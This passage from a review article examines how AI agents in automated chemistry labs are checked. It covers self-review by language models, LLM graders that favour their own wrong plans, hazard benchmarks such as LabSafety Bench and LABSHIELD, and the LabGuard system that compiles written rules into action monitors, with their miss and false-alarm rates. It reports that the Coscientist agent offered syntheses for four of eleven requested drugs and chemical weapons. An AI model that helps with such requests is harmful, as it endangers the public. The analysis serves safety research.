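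The agents that used o3-mini throughout offer a partial way around this, because they rarely called the tools even when they had them. Their results with a self-check are therefore close to results for a self-check alone. The best overall configuration, with several o3-mini agents, tools and a guided check, belongs to this group, so its accuracy probably owes little to the Python tools.

The team didn't make three other comparisons that would have been useful. They could have combined the guided and unguided checks, which they found had different strengths. Using GPT-4o as the unguided reviewer would have separated the effect of the question from that of the model. Finally, ordinary code can check units, plate sizes and temperature limits exactly, so coding those checklist items would have directly compared an external check with a self-check on the same faults.

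The team also didn't count how many errors each check found, missed or introduced. The scores compare protocols only on average, with and without a check, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them. None of the seven items on the guided checklist concerns hazards. In the reference protocol for Experiment 3, ammonia solution is sealed in capped vials and heated to 60 °C overnight. This raises the pressure in the vials, but the checklist covers only whether the heating lasts long enough.

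### Values that the request left out

Because F1 doesn't account for the values in a step, the team also compared temperatures, times and speeds with the reference. AutoLabs did well when these values were in the request. It almost never left out the cooling step in Experiment 4, where the request included cooling to 25 °C, but omitted it about half the time in experiments where the request didn't include cooling. A self-check can't do much about such omissions if its only sources are the same request and prompt.

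Some of the measured error comes from ambiguity in the requests. Experiment 3 calls for heating the samples "overnight", which is 480 minutes in the reference. AutoLabs' waiting times were off by 340 minutes on average, but a chemist who wrote 720 minutes would also have been marked wrong.

### Human review and the real machine

Four people tried AutoLabs, all authors of the paper. Three acted as non-experts, answering the agent's questions without correcting its mistakes. On the easier experiments, their protocols were less accurate than those from the automatic runs, in which the agent had to use its own judgement.

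The fourth, a systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well, was free to correct anything. Her protocols were better than the automatic ones in most of the experiments, but she missed several errors. She didn't notice that the stirring commands were missing in Experiment 3, or that AutoLabs had assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates in Experiment 4. According to the preprint's list of contributions, she had designed the five experiments herself, so a reviewer who had never seen them would presumably miss more.

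All five of her protocols loaded into Big Kahuna's software, and all five experiments then ran in a simulation mode that doesn't move the robot's arms. If the simulated protocols were the ones she had approved, as seems likely, the simulation passed plans with missing stirring commands and misplaced caps because Big Kahuna could have run them despite those errors.

The robot carried out only Experiments 1 and 2, the calibration samples and the electrolytes. Both involve mixing solutions, with some gentle heating in the second. The three syntheses, where a wrong dose or a missing cap would matter more, were only simulated. The work used one model of instrument in one laboratory, and Panapitiya and colleagues describe it as a case study. They suggest that the system could be adapted to other machines, such as Opentrons robots, by changing the prompt and the output format.

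## How well language models judge hazards and plans without tools

AutoLabs' developers never tested a self-check without tools. ChemCrow's developers ran a similar test in 2023, when they had GPT-4 grade answers to chemistry tasks, including some that GPT-4 had written itself.

### GPT-4 as a chemistry examiner

In ChemCrow's evaluation, four chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 without tools. A separate copy of GPT-4, also without tools and in the role of a teacher, rated GPT-4's answers higher. To keep the chemists from guessing which system had written each answer, Bran and colleagues shuffled the order and added a step that summarised ChemCrow's output in ordinary prose.

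*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that chemists gave ChemCrow an average score of 9.24 out of 10 and GPT-4 an average of 4.79. According to Bran and colleagues, the chemists saw little difference in the quality of the two systems' reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. GPT-4 without tools did better only on easy tasks such as making paracetamol, where it could probably rely on memory.

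The clearest case is Takemoto's catalyst, which ChemCrow's robot later made in a single reaction. GPT-4 without tools proposed a six-step route that included several unnecessary steps and didn't lead to the catalyst. The grader still gave this plan the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

Bran and colleagues infer that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. That fits the Takemoto case, but their results have other possible explanations. The grader's instructions limited it to judging whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, and didn't explicitly include checking the facts. The grader may also favor long, confident prose. A better prompt could fix the first problem and perhaps the second, but it can't make up for chemistry knowledge the model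 lacks.

The inference also can't hold for every task, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. For example, someone who could never devise a synthesis can still check whether an equation balances by counting the atoms on each side.

### Coscientist and dangerous requests

A model may also have to judge whether to help at all. Coscientist, another GPT-4 agent from 2023, could search the web, read equipment manuals and program laboratory instruments. In the preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes describe asking it to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis for four and refused the other seven.

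Five of the seven refusals came after the agent had searched for information about the substance, so GPT-4's own knowledge may not have been enough in those cases, and the search may have helped. Eleven requests to an obsolete model are weak evidence of a current model's refusal rate. But they do suggest a weakness in judging requests by name, since a model may not recognise a dangerous substance by an obscure name. Software that matches structures, like Costanzi's, doesn't depend on recognising the name.

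### Experiments on self-critique

Puzzles offer a cleaner test of whether a model can check its own work, because a program can decide with certainty whether an answer is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used several, including graph colouring. An example of graph colouring is assigning chemicals to a few cabinets so that no two incompatible chemicals share one. Finding an arrangement can be hard, but checking one only means going through the incompatible pairs.

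GPT-4 proposed an answer, either GPT-4 itself or an external program reviewed it, and GPT-4 tried again if the reviewer rejected it. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16% of the puzzles without review. Self-review reduced this to 2%, partly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. Review by the external program raised it to just under 40%. In a planning task about stacking blocks, self-review raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, and the external program raised it to nearly 90%.

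The block-stacking task also provides a rare direct measurement of how often a model misses invalid plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati compared GPT-4's verdicts on 100 plans with those of a standard plan-checking program. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its false-alarm rate was 2% and its miss rate was 84%. Because such a reviewer rarely rejects valid plans, a laboratory using it would get few complaints and might mistake that for a sign that it works.

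Stechly and colleagues also found that detailed criticism added little in some puzzles. Most of the benefit remained when the program only rejected wrong answers and GPT-4 tried again. In CLAIRify, by contrast, GPT-3 never fixed its draft without a list of errors. The results probably differ because trying again helps only when the model sometimes gets the answer right. GPT-4 could find a valid colouring by chance, but GPT-3 kept breaking the same unfamiliar grammar rules.

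*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports a similar weakness. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, but its score fell to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once and to 89% after a second review. Some earlier work had reported gains from self-correction, but it used the known correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising, and a laboratory doesn't have those for a new experiment.

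Newer models have clearly improved at planning since these results. Later in 2024, the group that ran the block-stacking tests gave the standard problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model of the same kind as o3-mini. It solved nearly 98% of them, but only about half when meaningless words replaced the names of the actions and objects. The case against self-checks therefore has to rest on tests of laboratory hazards rather than on GPT-4's graph-colouring results.

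### Questions about laboratory hazards

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* introduced ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions and answers. The best models outscored the best human chemists in the study on average, but the models also failed some basic tasks and gave overconfident predictions. Overconfidence is a particular problem when a model reviews hazards or plans, because a laboratory can't use the model's stated confidence to decide when to consult a chemist.

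*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.55%. Hints greatly improved weaker models but did little for the strongest, which suggests that the strongest models already had most of the relevant knowledge.

The scenarios required more than recognising a right answer. In one, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates, in a ventilated room with non-sparking electrical equipment. The model must list the risks that remain even if everyone uses the equipment correctly. The highest score on this kind of task was 67.85%, from GPT-4o-mini. Models did better at predicting the consequences of an action, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85%.

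The average scores on four types of hazard question show where the models struggled:

| What the model had to identify | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most common hazards | 70.31% |
| Harmful effects on the laboratory environment | 63.83% |
| Most likely safety incidents | 56.35% |
| Improper operation | 52.91% |

Of the four, models did worst on improper operation, which is probably the most relevant to reviewing a plan. A chemist already knows that ethanol burns, so a reviewer would help more by noticing that someone was about to use it incorrectly. Models also did worse in chemistry than in biology or physics.

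GPT-4o-mini ranked first, but it wrote longer lists than the other models, which gave it more chances to name a hazard on the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. Because the original score rewards long lists, it is also a poor measure of false alarms.

The most common problem in the multiple-choice answers, across all the models, was prioritizing the wrong safety concern. In the scenarios, models tended to focus on a few hazards that seemed serious and neglect others. They also made mistakes about chemistry. One question asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both harm the liver, but their effects only add up. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. Looking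 up each substance separately would not have answered the question.

ChemCrow-style agents gave inconsistent gains on the benchmark. Retrieving reference text often made the results worse, as it did for the best version of AutoLabs. Additional training on safety material substantially improved smaller models. People already rely on unaided models. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at least three out of five.

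### From answering questions to planning

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with pictures instead of written scenarios. A robot's head, torso and wrist cameras photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The benchmark has 164 tasks that a robot might do there, each with one of four risk levels. The robot should proceed at the lowest level, verify or correct its own work at the second, stop and alert a person at the third, and refuse at the highest.

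The models first answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They then had to identify the unsafe factors in each scene, explain the hazards and write a plan. The safety score in the table is the average of ten measures from this second part.

| Model | Multiple choice | Safety score | Unsafe factors found | High-risk tasks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 33.1% | 28.6% |
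| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 69.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 67.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 70.4% | 32.9% |

o3 had the best multiple-choice result of any model and underestimated the danger in almost half of the high-risk tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet tied on multiple choice but were nearly ten points apart on safety. A laboratory that picked its reviewer by exam results could easily pick the wrong one.

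GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the experts' lists, more than twice GPT-4o's share, but it still missed about 30%. Only 41.8% of the factors it named were on those lists, though some of the others may have been real hazards that the experts left out.

Sun and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning makes models more stable and less likely to underestimate risk, but that it remains fragile when the danger is high. The reasoning model o3 underestimated risk more often than GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the first part of that conclusion. Two versions of Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model offer a closer comparison and better support for it. The version trained to reason judged 61.4% of high-risk tasks correctly, compared with 27.1% for the other. Reasoning seems to help a given model, but a reasoning model won't always outperform a different model that lacks it.

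Human annotators got 92.0% on multiple choice and a safety score of 87.3 on the second part. People probably do outperform the models, but 87.3 against 53.7 isn't a reliable measure of how much. One of the measures in the safety score is the overlap between the unsafe factors a person or model names and those on the experts' list, calculated with the same formula as the Tanimoto similarity. Naming factors that aren't on the experts' list can only lower the overlap, so the overlap can't exceed the share of the experts' factors that the person or model found. The human results have an overlap of 87.8% and a share found of 84.8%, which is impossible if the team calculated both this way. The team may have marked people's answers simply as right or wrong.

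LABSHIELD shows a problem similar to ChemCrow's with using a model as a grader. GPT-4o judged whether each plan was workable and safe, and gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of those plans matched the experts' version. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap largely to a lenient judge. Some of it must have another cause, because there can be several safe ways to do a task. For that reason, they treat the match with experts mainly as a reference figure.

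When the team removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt, performance on safety fell substantially, so models don't reliably apply their safety knowledge unless prompted to. The models also focused too little on transparent glassware and too much on opaque, high-contrast objects. Close-up pictures from the wrist cameras and higher resolution both helped. A text-only self-check would avoid these visual errors, but it could not detect an unexpected beaker next to the hot plate.

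### From choosing an action to carrying it out

A model may judge correctly and still fail to carry out the right physical action. *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the choice and the action separately in a simulated weighing task with no chemical hazard. A sample of unknown mass sits on a balance, and the robot must bring the reading to a target by adding a 10, 20, 50 or 100 g weight. If the reading is 170 g and the target is 180 g, it needs the 10 g weight.

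| System | Trials | Right weight chosen | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 are models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. Each had trained on 180 demonstrations. Picking one of the four weights at random would succeed 25% of the time, so neither did better than chance. In one trial, π0.5 picked up the 100 g weight when the sample needed 10 g, and placed it on the balance successfully. A video of that trial would show a competent robot.

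The GPT-driven system chose correctly in all ten trials but failed to complete two of them, apparently after dropping the weight. Ten trials is a small sample. A system with a 75% chance of choosing correctly in each trial would still get all ten right about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). The GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for roughly 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused during that computation, but a real reaction on a heater would continue.

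An external check could calculate the required weight by subtracting the reading from the target. This would have ruled out the 100 g weight before the arm moved, without half an hour of computation. It could not have prevented the drops, which happened after the right weight was chosen.

### What a model can notice and a rule can't

Adding tools does not always improve an agent. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu et al., 2024), from the Ohio State group that later built SafetyCheck, describes a ChemCrow-like agent with 29 tools. The tools helped with specialised tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction, but on exam-style general chemistry questions the agent often did worse than the same model without tools. Those questions depend more on reasoning correctly through several steps, and calling tools gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

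That result is a good reason not to assume that an agent with 29 tools has better judgement than one with none. It isn't direct evidence against a gate, though, because it concerns answering questions, and a gate can work without making the model smarter.

Models also cover much more than any of the external checks described so far. Suppose a user asks an agent to warm the dye in ethanol overnight and to silence the room's vapour alarm first, because the noise is annoying. A GHS lookup would report that ethanol is flammable, as it does for every harmless use of ethanol, and a volume ledger would show no error. Neither check can represent an alarm. A language model might well flag the request, even without a written rule about alarms.

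Zhou and colleagues' example of open containers on hot plates is less contrived. A lookup by CAS number doesn't distinguish an open beaker from a sealed one, so it misses every hazard that depends on the difference. A model that finds two-thirds of the hazards in such scenarios is a poor final safeguard but still a useful addition to the lookup.

### When two reviews make the same mistake

A second model used as a reviewer can catch dangerous plans that the first one misses, but it helps less when both tend to miss the same plans.

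Suppose each reviewer misses a share $m$ of unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a plan with probability $m^2$. To allow for shared mistakes, let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss the same plans. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability $m$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

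The numerator is the excess of shared misses over what chance would produce, and the denominator is the largest that excess can be. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe plans ($m = 0.2$) and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of unsafe plans. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, both miss $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16$, or 12%. At $\rho = 1$, both miss 20%, so the second reviewer catches no unsafe plans that the first missed.

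In a laboratory with 40 unsafe plans among 1,000, one such reviewer would let 8 through. Adding a second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first's would reduce that to 1.6 on average, but one whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would leave 4.8. A crude external check that misses half of all unsafe plans, independently of the first reviewer, would leave 4, slightly fewer than the correlated reviewer, despite being much worse on its own.

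Correlation between reviewers' errors has one small advantage, which is that together they block fewer acceptable plans. If each of two reviewers wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable plans and either can stop a plan, they block 19% between them when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

The studies above don't give a value of $\rho$ for two models reviewing the same plan, but it is unlikely to be zero. Misplaced safety priorities were the leading problem for all the models in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, and Sun and colleagues describe the neglect of transparent glassware as systemic. Choosing a reviewer from a different company may lower the correlation, but probably won't remove weaknesses that models from different companies share.

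An external check can also be wrong if the model gives it incorrect input. This happened with AutoLabs' concentration function when the agent left "28%" out of "28% ammonia". An independent check would have needed to get the solution's concentration from another source, such as the bottle's barcode.

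## LabGuard: written safety rules turned into automatic monitors

Most laboratories have written safety rules in manuals, on labels and in operating procedures, but a robot's controller can't apply rules written in prose. ChemCrow and AutoLabs put their rules in the model's prompt, but the model might not follow them. VERID enforces its rules in code, which somebody has to write. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to convert written rules into code automatically. A language model translates each written rule into a structured record, a compiler turns the record into a small program called a monitor, and the monitor checks the robot's actions one by one.

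The model finishes turning the written safety rules into monitors before the robot starts. A person could therefore find its mistakes in the saved file, and an agent can't get past a monitor by rewording a request.

The simulated robot arm in these tests had no language model either. ACT, a program that learns arm movements from demonstrations, controlled it after training on about 50 scripted examples of each task. Yang and colleagues describe the monitors as independent of whatever proposes the actions, which is plausible, but they tested the monitors only with ACT.

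### Six fields

The worked example in the paper is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine, a toxic gas. The translated rule looks like this:

| Field | Value for this rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the kind of check |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO | Links the words to chemicals that the software tracks |
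| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance | The test itself |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the check runs |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens after a violation |

In symbols, the translator $G_\theta$ turns a rule $r$ into a record $z$. At each moment $t$, the compiled monitor takes the state of the laboratory $s_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$, and returns a verdict $v_t$:

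$$z = G_\theta(r), \qquad v_t = E(\text{compile}(z), s_t, a_t) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{modify}, \text{block}\}$$

Only $G_\theta$ is a trained model. The rest is ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time for the same state and action.

A mistake in one field can quietly disable a rule. If the translator leaves "transfer" out of the actions covered, the monitor will still stop the robot from pouring acid into the hypochlorite, but it won't run a check if the robot labels the same operation a transfer. On the F1 score, which AutoLabs' developers used for protocol steps, a list with two of the three actions gets 2 × 2/(2 + 3), or 0.80. LabGuard's best translator averaged 0.794 on rules from a kind of source it hadn't trained on.

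### From record to verdict

The compiler first verifies that every required field has an allowed value, that every substance appears in the software's register, and that its library contains a suitable check. It rejects any record that fails. This keeps a garbled rule from running, but each rejection also leaves the robot without a rule from the manual, so somebody needs to read the list of rejections.

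For the acid rule, the compiler selects a check that looks up pairs of substances in a table of incompatibilities, so some of the chemical knowledge comes from the table rather than from the translated sentence.

Suppose beaker B contains water, and the controller proposes to pour hydrochloric acid into it.

1. The action is a pour, so the monitor becomes active.
2. The monitor reads the recorded contents of both containers. Acid and water aren't a listed pair, so the pour goes ahead.
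3. The software adds the acid to its record for beaker B.
4. Some time later, the controller proposes to pour sodium hypochlorite into the same beaker. The pair is in the table, and the monitor blocks the pour before the arm moves.

The lookup works in both directions, so it doesn't matter which chemical went in first.

"Modify" is more useful for movement than for chemistry. For example, LabGuard can slow a movement without cancelling it. It also has fixed limits, separate from the translated rules, that keep the arm inside a set workspace and cap each joint at 80% of its maximum speed.

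### Training on 203 rules

Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from PubChem's GHS statements, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrases brought the total to 812 labelled examples. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed each one, and at least three had to agree on a label. The examples cover 15 constraint types, from chemical incompatibility (132 examples) to force limits (20).

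The team used this collection to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. Their best version, the hybrid, also uses hand-written patterns to recognise substance names.

The hybrid was trained on three of the four sources and tested on the fourth to see how well it handles unfamiliar wording. It was fairly reliable at identifying the actions a rule covers, but it reproduced the annotators' condition exactly for only 23.1% of the rules. A looser score that credits partial matches averaged 36.7 out of 100. These scores are somewhat harsh, because even the looser one can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different conditions.

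The researchers also held back every rule about hydrochloric acid and tested the translator on those rules. The hybrid scored 91.8 for the actions covered and got 57.2% of the conditions exactly right. This is encouraging for the acid example, although the test had only nine rules.

A valid record doesn't always produce the check the original author intended. PubChem's statements mostly concern exposure, ventilation, protective equipment, fire and waste, while the monitors LabGuard compiles from them mainly test the robot's movements, heating and the order of steps. The recorded state consists of containers, their contents and the position of the arm. It apparently has no entry for whether a fume hood is running, so a statement about ventilation has to be turned into a different check or dropped.

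### Seventy unsafe scenarios

For the most informative test, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 short scripts of states and actions, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, and ran the monitors on them without a real or simulated robot.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe cases caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained translator | 41 | 7 |
| Hand-written translations | 54 | 4 |

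The trained translator's figures are for the simpler version without the added patterns. The hybrid also caught 41, and its 85.4% precision implies the same seven false alarms.

Hand-written translations show what the monitors can do when nothing goes wrong in translation. They caught 54 cases. The remaining 16 needed kinds of monitor that the library doesn't include, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions, and every version missed all of them. The trained translator's results therefore break down as follows:

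| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 41 | 59% |
| Lost in translation | 13 | 19% |
| Outside every available monitor | 16 | 23% |

More training could recover at most the 13. The other 16 need new code and probably new information. Predicting a runaway reaction requires amounts, concentrations and an estimate of the heat, and a rule that two chemicals must stay apart includes none of these.

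A chemist could also recover the 13 by correcting the translations. The translator runs only once for each rule, so one person could read and correct all 203 translations in a few days. That would give a laboratory something like the hand-written results without a better model. Automatic translation looks more valuable for an organisation with thousands of rules, or with rules that change every week.

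Describing the equipment and correcting mistakes may take longer than writing the rules. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard with 15 hand-written rules for the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A researcher there needed about three hours to enter one custom rule and the equipment details. The team then spent about four more hours finding mistakes, including a location entered with a minus sign instead of a plus. LabGuard would also need a description of the equipment.

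*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a rough comparison for LabGuard's translation losses. It used OpenAI's o1 to write safety rules for robots doing general tasks. The rules had a precision of 95.56% but missed 29% of the unsafe cases. LabGuard's translator lost 24% of the cases that its monitors could have caught. The tests are too different for the similar numbers to mean much, but in both, a laboratory that trusted the generated rules would have had gaps it didn't know about.

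### Why the 13 went missing

"Lost in translation" describes these losses accurately, but the paper's explanation of them is incomplete. On the looser measure, the hybrid's conditions scored 87.5 for rules like those in its training data and 20.4 for rules from a new source, though another table gives 36.7 for what seems to be the same new-source test. Yet the share of unsafe scenarios caught barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.2%. If badly translated conditions were the main reason for the misses, that share should have fallen much more.

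Yang and colleagues attribute this stability to the actions covered. Once the right check runs at the right time, its built-in logic and the register of substances supply much of what the translation left out. The acid example fits this explanation because the table already contains the forbidden pair.

The scenarios may also be too easy to expose an incorrect condition. If a rule sets a limit of 80 °C and the translator writes 90 °C, the monitor will still stop a robot that tries to heat a flask to 150 °C but will miss one that heats it to 85 °C.

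In the row without a guard, 7 unsafe cases still counted as caught. The test scores outcomes, so those seven scripts presumably ended without harm. If the same seven are among the trained translator's 41, the guard prevented harm in 34 of the 63 cases that would otherwise have ended badly, or 54%.

### What fell from 39.5% to 23.8%

The paper's summary reports that LabGuard "reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% after monitor compilation". In the results table, the 39.5% is for a robot that already has monitors, which the compiler built from translations Qwen3-8B produced before any fine-tuning, though most readers would take it as the figure for a robot with no guard.

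| Translator behind the monitors | Episodes with an unsafe event |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 39.5% |
| Pattern matching | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untuned | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 28.7% |
| Hybrid | 23.8% |

An episode is one attempt at a task in the simulator. The table has no row for an unguarded robot, so the drop of 15.7 points measures the benefit of training the translator and adding the extra parts of the hybrid, not the benefit of having a guard.

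A laboratory that used the small model to translate its manual without fine-tuning would have done worse than one that used simple text patterns. With fine-tuning, the small model outperformed an untuned model nine times its size. But results varied by 6 to 9 points between the four test sources, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Even with the hybrid, nearly a quarter of the episodes included an unsafe event.

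### How many blocks would be justified?

The replay scripts were 70% unsafe. A working robot should propose far fewer unsafe actions than that, so the monitors' precision would be lower.

As an illustration, suppose that 1 action in 100 is unsafe and that the monitors perform as they did in the replay test, catching 41 of 70 unsafe actions and blocking 7 of 30 safe ones. For 10,000 actions, that gives:

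| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 2,310 | 7,590 | 9,900 |

Only 59 of the 2,369 blocks, about 2.5%, would be justified. With the hand-written translations, the share would rise to about 5.5%, so the monitors raise too many false alarms for this setting even when every rule is correct.

With only 30 safe cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%, assuming the cases were a random sample of safe actions. Even at 12%, fewer than 5% of the blocks would be justified.

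Wattoo and colleagues visited a second automated laboratory at their university, the Berlinguette Lab, which had stopped using its safety sensors because of the risk of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

### Routine tasks in the simulator

LabGuard interfered much less when the simulated robot did ordinary work, blocking or changing fewer than 0.5% of the controller's steps across 14 tasks. These runs used the virtual laboratory from *LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where tasks range from picking up an object to cleaning a beaker.

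The robot also completed each task slightly more often with the guard than without it. The largest gain was in heating a liquid, from 33.3% to 46.7%. But success on that task varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs, and the paper gives the number of attempts as 30 in one place and 90 in another. It is therefore safest to conclude only that the guard did not lower the success rate.

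An intervention rate below 0.5% is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 23% because the two figures count different things. The intervention rate is a share of the controller's steps, and every action contains many small steps. In a separate pouring test, an unguarded episode took 487 steps in 24 seconds. In the routine runs, the guard intervened in 0.31% of the steps in a pour. If those pours took about as long, the guard intervened once or twice per pour, and some of those interventions may only have slowed a joint.

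The safe cases in the replay test were probably harder as well, because a safe script is only a useful test if it looks a little like an unsafe one. Most steps in picking up a beaker involve nothing that could trigger a chemical monitor.

The paper reports that the hybrid intervened wrongly in 6.2% of safe cases or stretches of safe work. Using that figure as a middle estimate in the illustration raises the share of justified blocks to about 9%, so most blocks would still be needless.

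The low intervention rate also limits how many unsafe steps the guard can have stopped. If 1 step in 100 had been unsafe and the monitors had caught 59% of them, there would have been justified interventions on more than 0.5% of steps. Either unsafe steps were rarer than that or the guard missed more of them.

### The guard as its own examiner

In the routine runs, LabGuard itself logged between 0.2 and 0.6 safety violations per episode. Its log can include only violations that the monitors can represent, so it would not have recorded a violation if the robot had started a dangerous heat-releasing reaction. The log also can't be used to compare the guarded and unguarded robots, because the unguarded robot ran without LabGuard and so had no log.

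The separate pouring test does include that comparison, which Yang and colleagues ran with a weak controller in a scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. With the full guard, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%, while interventions rose to 3.2% of steps. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the guard, but according to the appendix, the team scored the runs by replaying them through the same compiled monitors. This treats guarded and unguarded runs equally, but hazards that the monitors don't detect go uncounted in both.

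Much of the improvement in that test came from the filter on the arm's speed and joint positions, which has little to do with written rules. Used alone, the filter cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9. Adding everything else, including the chemical checks, cut them to 0.6. Fixed motor limits, which need no language model, may be the most effective part of the system for a clumsy robot.

### Knowing what is in the container

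In all of LabGuard's tests, the monitors had a correct record of what each container held. In a real laboratory that record can be wrong, as VERID's ledger can. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish safety outside the simulator, where sensors are noisy and calibration drifts.

An accident in Atchison, Kansas, in October 2016 shows the harm a wrong record can do. A lorry driver delivering sulfuric acid to a food-ingredients plant connected his hose to the first unlocked pipe he saw, which led to the sodium hypochlorite tank. About 4,000 gallons of acid mixed with 5,850 gallons of hypochlorite, and more than 140 people sought medical attention, according to *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

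The driver believed that he was filling the acid tank. If the monitor's record had contained the same error, the monitor would have compared acid with acid and allowed the transfer. The rule in LabGuard's example also names hydrochloric acid, not sulfuric acid, so a table that listed only the hydrochloric pair would miss this transfer even if the record were correct.

A swimming-pool accident in California the year before involved the same two chemicals as the example, and an automatic guard that failed. Pools routinely receive both chemicals, which is safe as long as a pump keeps water moving through the pipe to dilute them. *Inhalational Chlorine Injuries at Public Aquatic Venues* (Wilken, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2017) reports that the controller had a flow sensor that should have stopped it from adding either chemical when the pump was off. The controller recorded zero flow for about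 16 hours but kept adding both because of an unexplained equipment failure. Staff switched off the alarm, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. When the pump came back on, chlorine entered the pool and 34 of about 50 bathers fell ill.

In this case, the recorded state was correct but the block didn't work. Wilken and colleagues recommend regular tests in which staff turn off the pump and time how long the feeders take to stop. A laboratory could test LabGuard's monitors similarly, using water in labelled bottles.

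The condition matters in the pool example because the danger depends on flow and concentration. A rule that forbade the two substances from ever meeting would shut down a healthy pool. Yang and colleagues list volume and temperature in LabGuard's record, but not flow or concentration.

Better sensing can narrow the gap between what is recorded and what is actually on the bench. Veeramani and Cooper (2025) combine two sets of cameras with a gas sensor in a robotic chemistry workflow, and report no misses or false alarms in simulated risk scenarios. A gas sensor doesn't depend on a label or a ledger, but it responds only after some gas has formed.

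RABIT, the hand-written guard for the Hein Lab, also compares its record with the devices' actual state after each command and stops the experiment if they differ. A colleague of the developers, acting as a careless programmer, introduced 16 errors into scripts for a mock-up of the laboratory with inexpensive robot arms and cardboard equipment. RABIT caught 8 of the errors at first, 12 after the developers improved it, and 13 with the help of a simulator. It raised no false alarms in any of these tests.

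Some of the errors that RABIT missed left the robot arm without a vial, but the arm carried on with the rest of the experiment. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT couldn't detect whether the gripper was holding anything.

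## Limits built into live instruments

LabGuard's monitors have guarded only a simulated arm. Developers who connect agents to real instruments often start with a simpler safeguard, a check inside the function that moves a motor or starts a measurement. Whatever the model writes, the motor moves only if the function's code accepts the request. The check tests little beyond the request itself, so a request that passes can still ruin a sample.

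### A range check in the motor function

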